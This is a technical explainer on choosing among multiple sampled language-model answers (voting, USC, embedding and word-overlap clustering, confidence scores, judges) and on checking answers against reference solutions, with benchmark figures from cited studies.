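The study's explanation is that models overlook information in some parts of a long input. Unlike a selector's bias towards some candidates, this affects the candidates themselves. In one experiment, a model had to identify which of up to 30 documents contained the answer to a question. In nearly 60% of cases where the right document came last of 30, none of the eight samples identified it, so even oracle selection would have failed. Taking more samples reduced accuracy on this task, because the extra ones repeated the same mistake and added votes for it.

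Changing the input for each sample, for example by first retrieving a few relevant passages, may be a better use of the budget. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may use long inputs more evenly, but a developer should still compare the results with a single greedy answer before adopting eight samples.

### Measuring agreement without a selection prompt

The extended vote described earlier returns the candidate with the largest total similarity to the others. Because it doesn't put the candidates into a selection prompt, their order doesn't bias the choice and their combined length can't exceed the context window. The choice depends instead on how the vote measures similarity.

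The grouping method in the first table uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two candidates with embeddings eᵢ and eⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, eᵢ·eⱼ / (‖eᵢ‖‖eⱼ‖). Ontalvilla and colleagues select as follows:

1. Calculate an embedding for each candidate.
2. Merge the most similar candidates step by step into larger groups, and keep the grouping that separates them most clearly.
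3. Take the group with the most members.
4. Return the candidate closest to that group's average.

Returning the candidate *farthest* from the average of all the embeddings gave a correct answer only 30.0% of the time with 256 Llama candidates on MATH-500, compared with 52.8% for a random pick. Outliers were therefore usually wrong. Grouping the candidates mattered less for Llama, where the one nearest the overall average did equally well, but it raised Qwen's accuracy by 4.5 points, also with 256 candidates.

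Embeddings of whole maths solutions reflect wording and method as well as the result, so two solutions that differ only in the last step can have similar embeddings but different answers. With the same 256 Llama candidates, grouping whole solutions scored 63.9%, grouping only the extracted final answers scored 69.2%, and the exact vote scored 71.9%.

Oh and Lee try to remove this weakness by training the embeddings to reflect the final answer. Their method, Latent Self-Consistency, adds six artificial tokens to the end of each candidate. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.) The model processes these six tokens and reuses its stored calculations for the rest of the text. The average of its internal representations of the six, scaled to length 1, is the embedding zᵢ. Candidate i then gets the score

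wᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / 0.5), summed over all j ≠ i,

and the method returns the candidate with the highest score. The exponential gives more weight to close matches. A rise in similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1.10 to the sum, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.27.

Training changes only the six artificial tokens. It pulls together the embeddings of candidates with the same final answer and pushes apart those with different answers. Oh and Lee needed 2,670 training examples for the small Llama model. The next table gives average scores across six short-answer tests and across a set of long-answer tests, with ten candidates per question.

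| Model | Short: vote | Short: USC | Short: latent | Long: USC | Long: latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 64.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

The gain over USC is large only for the small Llama model on short answers, where a plain vote does equally well. The method's low overhead and flexibility are stronger reasons to use it. It added at most 0.9% to the running time, handled both short and long answers, and gave a confidence score. On MATH, that score differed from the actual accuracy by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for the vote share in a plain vote. On long TruthfulQA answers the difference was about 22 points, so the score needs recalibrating there before use.

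With the small Llama model, selecting answers with an off-the-shelf sentence encoder gave 43.9% accuracy on MATH, compared with 44.8% for USC and 52.6% for Latent Self-Consistency. When Oh and Lee trained the encoder in the same way as Latent Self-Consistency, accuracy rose to 50.4%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training the embeddings to reflect which answers are the same, and someone without access to a model's internals can get much of it by training a separate encoder.

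A method that finds the majority more reliably doesn't always choose better answers. On long TruthfulQA answers, Latent Self-Consistency with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model chose an answer from the majority 94.1% of the time, against 86.5% for USC. Yet GPT-4.1 rated more of USC's choices as true, 50.6% against 48.8%. This small gap fits the idea that a selector can sometimes do better by choosing an answer outside the majority.

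### Word overlap and spectral clustering

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) compares words directly instead of using embeddings. For each pair of candidates, it calculates the Jaccard similarity of their single words, their pairs of neighbouring words and their runs of three words. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct items two texts share divided by the number of distinct items in both together. *ModeX* adds the three results to get a similarity Aᵢⱼ between 0 and 3.

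The program then looks for the largest group of similar candidates:

1. Give each candidate i a number fᵢ so that similar candidates get similar numbers. Formally, f minimises Σ Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² with Σ fᵢ = 0 and Σ fᵢ² = 1.
2. Split the candidates into those with fᵢ ≥ 0 and those with fᵢ < 0.
3. Divide the total similarity between the two halves by the smaller of the halves' own totals. If the result is below 0.8, the split is clear enough, so keep the larger half and return to step 1.
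4. Otherwise stop, and return the candidate with the largest total similarity to the remaining ones.

Word overlap can mislead when answers are short. "The answer is 30" and "the answer is 32" disagree, but they share three of five distinct words, two of four word pairs and one of three word triples, and these fractions add up to a similarity of 1.43. "The answer is 30" and "30 numbers qualify" share only one of six words and score 0.17, although they agree. Full solutions contain many more words, and candidates with similar reasoning tend to share them, so the measure works better there than this example suggests.

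With 16 candidates from Qwen2.5-7B, ModeX passed 75.6% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 69.9% for a single sample. On 300 problems from MATH-500 it scored 78.0%, compared with 71.0%. Choi and Li did not test USC, so their results don't show whether ModeX beats a prompt that asks for consensus. The closest method they tested, in which a model reads all 16 candidates and picks the best one for accuracy, clarity and reasoning, scored 65.2% on HumanEval and 74.7% on the maths problems.

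They also replaced word overlap with an ordinary sentence encoder, and accuracy on the maths problems fell from 78.0% to 70.7%, no better than with a single sample. This matches what Oh and Lee found for an untrained encoder on MATH, though Ontalvilla and colleagues had more success with a much larger embedding model.

A faster version, ModeX-Lite, compares unfinished candidates every 100 tokens and drops the outliers, so the model doesn't have to complete all of them. On news summaries, it took 7.2 seconds with four candidates, compared with 5.5 for a single sample and 10.7 for the judge. With 16 candidates, it scored higher than full ModeX on HumanEval with Qwen (78.7%) but lower on maths (75.3%). It may do worse on maths because it compares solutions before they reach their conclusions.

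### Minimum Bayes risk decoding with a judge

These methods are all variants of an older idea from machine translation, minimum Bayes risk decoding. It treats the candidates as a sample of possible right answers and returns the one that scores highest on average when each candidate in turn is used as the reference answer.

It uses the extended vote's sum, Σⱼ s(yᵢ, yⱼ), but replaces s with u(yᵢ, yⱼ), the score of candidate yᵢ when yⱼ is the reference.

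A language model can supply u. The developer shows it the question, one candidate and another candidate as the reference, and asks for a score, say from 1 to 10. Unlike a word-overlap measure, the model can recognise that "30 numbers qualify" and "the answer is 30" agree. It can also mark down a candidate that matches the reference's answer but explains it badly. Long candidates are less of a problem than in a USC prompt because each prompt contains only two candidates.

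However, comparing each candidate with every other one takes N(N − 1) calls for N candidates. That is 12 calls for four candidates, 56 for eight and 1,560 for forty, while USC needs only one. Comparing each candidate with only a few randomly chosen references reduces the number of calls but makes the scores noisier.

Oh and Lee's results show how much the choice of u matters. One of their baselines is a low-compute version of the same scheme that uses weighted word overlap. With the small Llama model, it scored higher than USC on short answers (70.0 against 67.7) and lower on long ones (63.8 against 64.8). With Qwen3-8B, it scored lower than USC on short answers and higher on long ones. These results don't carry over to a judge model, whose scores depend on its own abilities and prompt, so a developer would need to compare the judge with USC on the task at hand before adopting a method that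 needs the extra calls.

### Scoring candidates by the model's own confidence

Another family of methods ignores agreement and scores each candidate from the probabilities the model assigned while writing it. Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues introduced, measures how far these probabilities are from uniform. For a candidate of n tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens, it is

C = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V·pᵢⱼ),

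where pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary item j at step i. If the model considers every token equally likely, each probability is 1/V and C is 0. The more the model concentrates on a few tokens, the larger C becomes. The method returns the candidate with the largest C. It needs no further text from the model, but it does need the full probabilities, which many commercial services don't release. In that case another model has to estimate them by reading the candidate.

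Lee and colleagues compared it with USC and with their own method, ReFeri, which uses a few example questions with correct answers. A candidate scores well if it is likely given these examples. It loses points if adding it to the examples makes the answer to the most similar one much easier to predict, which can be a sign that the candidate merely copies the examples' style. The table gives average scores over seven tests with five candidates. Llama 3.1 8B scored the candidates in every row, including those that GPT-4o wrote.

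| Candidates from | Random pick | USC | Self-certainty | ReFeri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.4 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.4 | 48.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Self-certainty beat USC by a clear margin only when Llama scored its own candidates. It was designed to use probabilities from the model that wrote the answers, and in the other two rows they come from a different model.

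Even there, self-certainty can lose accuracy as the number of candidates grows. In Ontalvilla and colleagues' test on MATH-500, self-certainty with Llama scored 55.0% with 16 candidates but 51.7% with 256, which was lower than the score for a single sample. USC scored 60.0% with 16 candidates. A larger pool is more likely to include a wrong answer with very high confidence, which a rule that picks the most confident candidate will select.

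Choi and Li tested a simpler rule that returns the candidate with the highest average token probability. With 16 candidates from Llama models, it solved 33.5% of the HumanEval problems and 48.0% of the maths problems, about the same as ModeX's 32.3% and 49.3%. With Qwen, the two methods' scores match to two decimal places on all four measures of summary quality. This looks like a copying error, so the summary scores are probably not a reliable comparison.

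Confidence works better as a weight in a vote than as a replacement for the vote. Lee and colleagues ranked five candidates by their ReFeri score, gave five votes to the best and one to the worst, and added up the votes for each final answer. In a single run over the seven tests, this weighted vote scored 52.4 with Llama's candidates, compared with 50.1 for a plain vote and 51.9 for ReFeri alone. With GPT-4o-mini, the weighted vote scored 64.9, the plain vote 64.2 and ReFeri alone 63.4. The weighted vote only works where a program can tell which answers are equal.

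### Selecting by quality instead of agreement

Selecting by agreement, as USC does, gains little from more candidates once there are enough to identify the model's most typical answer. If a judge scores each candidate's quality instead, every extra candidate can help, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an unusually good answer. However, scoring quality is harder than finding agreement, and USC was designed to avoid it.

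*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all positive weights. Suppose two criteria are for useful content, with weights of 5 and 3, and a third is for a harmful statement, with a weight of −2. An answer that contains only the first piece of useful content and the harmful statement scores (5 − 2)/(5 + 3), or 0.375.

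They sampled 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers per question and had one of two mid-sized open models pick the highest-scoring answer. This best-of-N selection beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with four samples to 17.2 with forty, an increase of about 2.8 points each time the number of samples doubled. The candidates' average quality stayed close to that of a single answer, so the gain came from choosing well among them.

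But another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the outcome. If the judge and the grader share a bias, perhaps towards long answers, the judge will tend to select answers that the grader overrates, and the measured gain will be larger than the real one. More samples could make this worse by giving the judge more such answers to choose from. One of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same model family as the grader. The gain is therefore good evidence that a judge can find answers another model will rate highly, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement doctors or scientists would confirm.

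The rubrics also matter because they list what a good answer to each question contains, which gives the judge much of the information in a reference answer. A developer choosing among answers to a new question usually has no such list, and the result may not hold for a judge told only to pick the best answer.

Choi and Li's judge had only a general instruction, and it gained much less from extra candidates. When the number of candidates from Qwen increased from 4 to 16, its score rose from 71.7% to 74.7% on maths but fell from 70.1% to 65.2% on HumanEval. It also read all the candidates in one prompt, so it had the same problems with length and order as USC. The tasks and models differ too much to say which factor mattered most, but scoring candidates one at a time does remove the effects of their order.

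Checking one criterion per call also multiplies the number of calls, so a judge needs 400 calls for 40 candidates and ten criteria. Zhang and colleagues found that checking all the criteria in one call made the verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two judges became more lenient, especially towards criteria early or midway in the list, so position effects can return through the order of the criteria. Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties between answers than yes-or-no verdicts, which helps when picking a single winner.

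Each additional candidate also gives the judge another chance to accept a bad answer. Suppose a judge gives full marks to 5% of bad answers, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of four bad answers gets full marks is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With forty bad answers, it is 87%. If a question is so hard that good answers are rare, a large pool may contain more bad answers with full marks than good answers. Voting doesn't have this particular problem, because one persuasive wrong answer still counts as only one vote.

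### Matching the method to the task

The sample counts in the table are starting points taken from the experiments described here, most of which used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The extra computation does not include generating the candidates.

| Kind of answer | Method | Samples to try first | Extra cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, and a program can extract it | Plain vote | 16 or more | Almost none | The most common answer is wrong |
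| Code or short answers that are hard to extract, from a capable model | USC | 4 to 8 | One call | Choice depends on order |
| Code or long text, with many or very long candidates | Grouping by embeddings | 16 to 64 | One embedding per candidate | Similar wording hides different results |
| Mixed short and long answers, on a model the developer runs | Latent Self-Consistency | About 10 | Under 1% more time, plus training | Confidence is unreliable on long answers |
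| Summaries or code, with no budget for further model calls | ModeX | 8 to 16 | Almost none | Paraphrases count as disagreement |
| Any, if token probabilities are available | Self-certainty, preferably as a weight in a vote | 5 to 16 | None, or one reading per candidate | Picks confident mistakes from large pools |
| Free text with no rubric and a generous budget | Minimum Bayes risk with a judge | 4 to 8 | 12 to 56 calls | Depends on the judge's scores |
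| Advice or explanations with a rubric for each question | Best-of-N with a judge | 4, then up to 40 if tests show a gain | At least one call per candidate | The judge rewards the wrong qualities |
| Answers about a long document | One greedy answer as the baseline | 1 | None | The model overlooks part of the document |

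## Checking an answer against a reference

When a dataset has a reference answer for every question, a developer can grade each candidate on its own instead of comparing it with the others. The checker has to decide whether the candidate and the reference mean the same thing, and much of that work doesn't need a language model.

### From rules to a model

A language model can serve as a fourth step after the three that an ordinary marking program performs:

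1. Extract the final answer. Many prompts tell the model to put it in a box, which a program can find easily.
2. Normalise it, for example by writing all fractions in one form and removing degree signs.
3. Compare it with the reference, first character by character and then, for formulas, with algebra software.
4. Send the pair to a language model if the rules can't settle it.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) used parts of this sequence to mark answers from five open models on four sets of competition questions. Answers to AIME 2025, a maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an exact match was enough. In the other three sets, an answer can be a formula or, in science, a short phrase, and a language model decided whether it was correct. Extraction failed for 0.25% of responses overall, but for 4.1% of one model's responses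 to one maths set. If the program can't find a correct answer in a response and marks it wrong, it falsely rejects the answer before comparing it with the reference.

The error rates depend on which cases reach the model in step 4. Rules rarely accept a wrong answer, so one design lets their acceptances stand and sends only the answers they reject to a model. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for this purpose. According to Gupta and Joshi, it adds only 6% to the time of each training step.

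Suppose the rules accept a share a₁ of wrong answers and reject a share r₁ of right ones, and the model has the corresponding rates a₂ and r₂ on the answers that reach it. The combined checker then has

false acceptance rate = a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂

false rejection rate = r₁r₂.

In the MATH-500 results from Gupta and Joshi's survey, rules accept 0% of wrong answers and reject 10.4% of right ones, while a language model accepts 33.6% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of right ones. If the model rechecks the answers that the rules reject, and its error rates are the same on those answers, the combination rejects only 1.7% of right answers. But it still accepts 33.6% of wrong ones, because the rules pass every wrong answer on to the model.

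Rules that can definitively mark an answer wrong, as well as right, reduce this problem. If the answer must be a whole number, the reference is 12 and the extracted answer is 13, the rules can reject it without a model. The model then checks only the answers that the rules can't parse, such as a sentence or an unfamiliar formula.

### Two equivalence prompts

The model in step 4 needs a definition of what counts as the same answer. Iwase and colleagues print two prompts with different definitions, both of which require a plain YES or NO. One comes from FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of 100 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and the other follows MathArena, a project that tests models on recent maths competitions.

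Under the FrontierScience-Olympiad prompt, an answer counts as correct if it matches the reference or is equivalent to it. Examples of equivalence in the prompt include a rearranged formula, another name for the same compound, and the same quantity in other units. A number also counts if it is "within 1 decimal place rounding of the reference answer", such as 6.69 for 6.7. Under the MathArena prompt, the two answers must be "numerically identical". Their formats can differ, as with fractions and decimals, but the model must reply NO if the values differ or if one answer isn't numerical.

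The table applies the wording of each prompt to five pairs. A model may not follow the wording exactly.

| Reference | Answer | FrontierScience-Olympiad | MathArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | accept | accept |
| 6.7 | 6.69 | accept | reject |
| ethanol | C₂H₅OH | accept | reject |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | accept | unclear |
| (x + 1)² | x² + 2x + 1 | accept | unclear |

The MathArena prompt doesn't mention units, so a model could compare the durations, which are equal, or the numbers 3 and 180, which differ. The last pair is unclear because the prompt contradicts itself. Its rule excludes non-numerical answers, but one of its examples accepts "1+x" for "x+1".

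The other prompt has a vague tolerance. Read literally, it accepts 0.01 when the reference is 0.04, because both round to 0.0 at one decimal place. It is much stricter for large numbers, rejecting 6,690 for 6,700 but accepting 6.69 for 6.7, although the relative error is the same. A relative tolerance treats these two pairs alike, but it can accept a wrong whole number, as Xin found with 10,001 and 10,000. The right tolerance therefore depends on the question.

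Iwase and colleagues used the stricter prompt for two maths competitions whose answers are whole numbers or exact expressions. In these competitions, 1.41 is wrong if the reference is √2, because the task is to find the exact value. For a measured quantity in physics, rejecting 6.69 would usually be too harsh. The choice of prompt can change a score even when the answers stay the same, so anyone who reports a score should print the prompt with it. The choice of judge matters too. In this work each model judged its own answers, though the researchers also re-scored most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

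Neither prompt includes the question. This makes the call shorter, but whether two answers are equivalent sometimes depends on the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists rejecting 12/36 when the reference is 1/3 as a false rejection, but that verdict would be right for the simplification question described earlier. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives another example: 1 + 3.14 is not the same as 1 + π if a question asks for an exact value, but 1 + 3.14 may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value.

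### What rules miss and what models let through

Xu and colleagues took the correct answers that a rule-based program had rejected and used a language model to sort them into seven classes with 31 subtypes. The most common cause was ordinary words in the reference or the answer. The second was formatting, such as a missing space or a different delimiter. The third was notation, as when the reference is the interval (2, 5] and the answer is 2 < x ≤ 5. The problem was worst for a collection of Chinese school questions, where more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

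A long list of rules can cover many of these cases, but each new dataset brings others. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHYBench, a set of physics problems. The problem is to find the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth, of the same weight P, rests on top. The reference is √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference. The benchmark's program, which scores formulas by their edit distance from the reference, gave the model's answer a score of zero.

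Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 152 such failures on three benchmarks with questions from public sources. In each case, the program had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol as wrong. The physicists found that the marking or the benchmark's own materials were at fault in 148 cases, and that the model had made a mistake in only four.

On PRISM-Physics, one of the three, the model's score rose from 13.0% to 94.6%. The physicists had removed 26 of the 100 questions as faulty. Even if the model had scored zero on those 26, removing them would have raised its score only to 17.6%, so most of the increase came from the new evaluation. That evaluation used a language model instead of rules to check the answers, but it also used a common prompt to generate them, which may have helped. Because the physicists examined only questions that the model seemed to have failed, they couldn't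 find wrong answers that the original program had accepted.

Language-model checkers recognise more ways of writing an answer, but they make other mistakes. Liu and colleagues had experts check 5,000 verdicts by hand and grouped the causes of error into more than 20 categories. Some checkers were too lenient towards conceptual errors in fluent responses, while others rejected correct answers because of their format. References that contained several valid answers also caused errors. When any one of those answers is enough, a checker should not require all of them.

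Checkers differ more on difficult cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which general-purpose models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8. They also report that when several checkers disagreed about an answer, it was usually wrong, which suggests that some checkers accept wrong answers too easily. Checkers can also accept a response because of superficial wording that has nothing to do with the answer.

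### What the published error rates are shares of

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from many studies. The table shows the rates for checkers that compare an answer with a reference. In two of the rows, the false rejection rate is 100% minus the recall, which is the share of right answers that a checker accepts.

| Checker | Questions | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | several maths datasets | – | 7–14% |
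| Rules | general science | – | 42–65% |
| Rules | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |

The science figures show how poorly rules made for mathematics work on other subjects. On the maths datasets, at least 99% of the accepted answers were right, but the false acceptance rate missing from the third column can't be calculated from this, because it is the share of *wrong* answers that are accepted. If 90% of all answers are right, a checker can accept a noticeable share of the wrong ones and 99% of the answers it accepts can still be right.

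The two rates in the last row come from Cai and colleagues, who studied how marking errors affect the training of language models. The false positive rate, 33.6%, is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate, 16.2%, is the share of right answers that it rejects. The first rate doesn't mean that a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how often the model that wrote them is right. Suppose a checker with these rates marks 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. It accepts about 670 right answers and 67 wrong ones, so 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 300 of the 1,000 are right, it accepts about 251 right answers and 235 wrong ones, so 48% of the accepted answers are wrong. A developer who knows both rates can correct the overall score, but the correction doesn't identify which accepted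 answers are wrong.

The rates also come from one checker on one set of answers. Gupta and Joshi describe the checker only as an "LLM verifier", and other models or prompts may do much better. Still, this checker had higher rates of both kinds of error than the rules did, so replacing rules with a language model doesn't necessarily reduce false rejections.

The 38.5% from Xu and colleagues is the share of rejected responses that were right, although their abstract presents it as a share of all model-generated responses. The false rejection rate is instead the share of all right answers that the program rejected. They generated about a million responses, four to each of more than 250,000 problems, and the program rejected 87,000 right ones. If nearly all the responses outside the rejected group passed and were right, the false rejection rate was roughly 10%, close to the other results for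 rules on mathematics.

AceMath-7B-RM, which rejected 39.2% of right answers, is the survey's main counterexample to the claim that models are lenient. However, it is a reward model, trained to score a solution rather than compare it with a reference. The wrong answers in that test were also artificially corrupted, and the mistakes a model makes by itself may be harder to spot. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models check whether an answer is equivalent to a reference.

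### Trained checkers and learned rules

The two ways to improve on a prompted general-purpose model are to train a model specifically for checking and to learn new rules from the checker's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues trained a model called CompassVerifier to check answers. They collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. Three Qwen models of different sizes marked the responses first, and the researchers discarded those on which all three agreed, since they were too easy to be useful. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, then marked the rest with several prompts. Responses that got the same verdict from every prompt went into the training data. People marked the others, many of which became a test set called VerifierBench.

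They then added three kinds of training data. For the first, DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three equivalent versions of a reference formula, and algebra software confirmed they were equal. The second reproduced the categories of error found in the 5,000 hand-checked verdicts. The third varied the wording of the prompts so that the checker would not depend on one wording.

AutoVerifier keeps the model fixed and changes the rules around it:

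1. Run the current checker on 5,000 answers with known verdicts and collect its mistakes.
2. Group mistakes that recur and write a "rule card" for each group. The card states when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to abstain, and lists examples and counterexamples.
3. If the comparison can be exact, turn the card into code that returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". If it needs judgement, add it to the model's prompt as guidance.
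4. Run the new code on all 5,000 answers, and keep it only if it makes no new mistakes.

The rules stay fixed after this. The code checks each new answer first, and the model, GPT-5.4-Mini, checks only those for which none of the code gives a verdict.

A card for the π example could apply when the reference is a decimal and the answer contains π. Its code would calculate the answer's decimal value, round it to the same number of digits as the reference, and compare the two numbers. It would abstain if the question asked for an exact value.

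The next table gives accuracy, the percentage of verdicts that match the benchmark's labels. Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracies in the last two rows themselves with GPT-5.4-Mini. CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B is a trained 4-billion-parameter checker that can run calculations, and its average covers only three benchmarks.

| Checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | Average |
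|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.55 | 70.76 | 46.68 | 61.52 | 57.38 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 66.95 | 76.00 | 60.32 | 59.92 | 65.80 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55 | 87.90 | 86.24 | 90.80 | 89.37 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.60 | 91.90 | 89.70 | – | 92.73 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, official prompts | 96.30 | 90.29 | 86.76 | 90.77 | 91.03 |
| AutoVerifier | 96.75 | 92.43 | 89.92 | 93.11 | 93.05 |

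AutoVerifier's average is 3.68 points higher than CompassVerifier's, but the rule cards account for only part of this. With the benchmarks' own prompts, GPT-5.4-Mini was already 1.66 points ahead. The cards added the other 2.02 points, 1.76 from the code and 0.26 from the prompt. The code also cut calls to the model by 32%, which may matter more than the accuracy gain to someone marking millions of answers.

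CoSineVerifier, a small trained model that can calculate, is almost as accurate as AutoVerifier, which uses a commercial model with learned rules. On the three benchmarks for which CoSineVerifier has scores, AutoVerifier averages 93.03%, only 0.3 points higher.

The low scores for exact match partly reflect how the benchmarks were built. On VerifierBench, the ratio of right to wrong answers is about 4 to 6, and another 7% of the cases are invalid. A program that rejected every answer would score roughly 56% to 63%, depending on how invalid cases are scored, so exact match's 61.52% doesn't show that it can tell right answers from wrong ones. The benchmark also contains few easy cases, so a checker with 91% accuracy there probably does better on ordinary answers.

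Liu and colleagues left out numerical answers for which the acceptable tolerance was unclear, so VerifierBench doesn't test cases like 6.69 and 6.7, where two reasonable prompts give opposite verdicts. Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. Two checkers with 93% accuracy could differ greatly in how many wrong answers they accept, so a developer who needs to avoid one kind of error has to measure it separately.

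Rule cards can also be easier to adapt than a trained checker, because a developer can read a card and delete it if a task uses another convention. A trained checker's conventions are part of the model, so changing them may take more training. But rule cards reflect only the conventions of the people who labelled the 5,000 examples. If those people accepted rounded values of π and a new task requires exact ones, the cards will lead to wrong verdicts until someone changes them.

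### When the reference is wrong

If the reference is wrong, a more accurate equivalence check rejects the right answer more reliably. Xu and colleagues' two language models found three questions with wrong references while examining rejected answers. That is very few for such a large dataset, but the search wasn't systematic, so the true number may be higher.

Gupta and Joshi cite larger figures from other datasets: 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong, and 62% of a sample of database questions contained labelling errors. They also cite an experiment in which Zhu and Kang collected model answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately false labels. On inspection, 16.4% of these answers were right. Some of the references were incomplete, and in other cases the equivalence check had failed.

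Liu and colleagues' annotators also use the label "invalid" when the question is ambiguous or the reference is wrong. This keeps a model from losing credit for such faults, but only if someone notices them.

Ansari and colleagues' work on CMT-Benchmark gives the clearest estimate of how much faulty questions and reference answers lower a model's score. The benchmark has 50 questions about the theory of solids and other condensed matter. After physicists repaired 29 of them and dropped one, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The same model-based checking procedure marked the answers before and after the repairs, so a change of checker can't explain the rise. Wrong references account for only part of it, because some repairs added a missing assumption or convention to the question.

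Results are harder to interpret when experts drop many questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, the same researchers kept 116 of 202 questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had originally got all 86 dropped questions wrong, its original score on the other 116 would have been about 82%. Dropping questions could therefore account for the whole increase, and how meaningful the increase is depends on whether the physicists were right about the questions' faults.

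In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid equivalence problems. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, many of which have formulas as answers. They considered having a language model compare the formulas, but decided this would add another source of error. Instead, they gave values for the quantities in each problem and asked for a number. They included values for irrelevant quantities too, so the list doesn't reveal which ones belong in the formula. Two questions still left a convention open, so the marking key had to allow for the different conventions the models used.

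The references caused more trouble. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems. When the experts who had contributed those problems rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. With so few problems, each uncorrected reference would have lowered the score by two percentage points.

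As models improve, it becomes more common for the model to be right when the reference is wrong. Suppose 4% of the references are wrong, and the model's mistakes are independent of them. A model that gets 40% of questions wrong disagrees with the reference on about 42% of them, and is right in only 6% of those disagreements. A model that gets 2% wrong disagrees on about 6% of questions, and is right in two thirds of those. When a strong model disagrees with the reference, a developer should therefore check the reference first.

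However, checking only the disagreements can make a score too high, because it finds right answers that the marking rejected but misses wrong answers that match a wrong reference. Chandra and colleagues chose problems whose answers are hard to guess, so a model would rarely arrive at the same wrong number as an expert. On yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, a model can easily give the same wrong answer as the reference, so experts should also check a random sample of the accepted answers.

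## How strong the checker must be

Without a reference answer, a checker may need to be able to solve the problem itself. If so, it adds little on questions that developers' best model gets wrong, which is where they most need a checker.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a search, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work. Written solutions can also be easier to check, because the solver has to come up with an idea, while the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. One invalid step is enough to reject the solution.

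How much easier checking is than solving depends on what the answer contains. If a model replies "30" to the earlier question about three-digit numbers of the form "ab5" and gives no working, the checker has to do the count itself. Accepting a solution is also harder than rejecting one, because the checker has to establish that nothing is missing. A proof that overlooks a case may contain no false sentences. The checker has to work out which cases exist to find the gap, which is part of solving the problem.

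### Checking olympiad proofs step by step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions. After discarding unsuitable responses, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Human annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, had the official solutions at hand and labelled every step as right or wrong. The labelling and three rounds of review took more than 500 hours.

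A step counted as right only if it was true, was properly justified and did not rely on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 1,080 steps (58%) were right. Far fewer complete solutions were entirely right. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong steps.

Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models label the same steps. Their main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of right steps that the checker accepts and the share of wrong steps that it rejects, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%. They also publish the harmonic mean of the two shares. If A is the ordinary mean and F the harmonic mean, the two shares are A ± √(A² − AF). The error rates in the table come from these shares. All figures are percentages.

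| Checker | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 56.3 | 2.5 |
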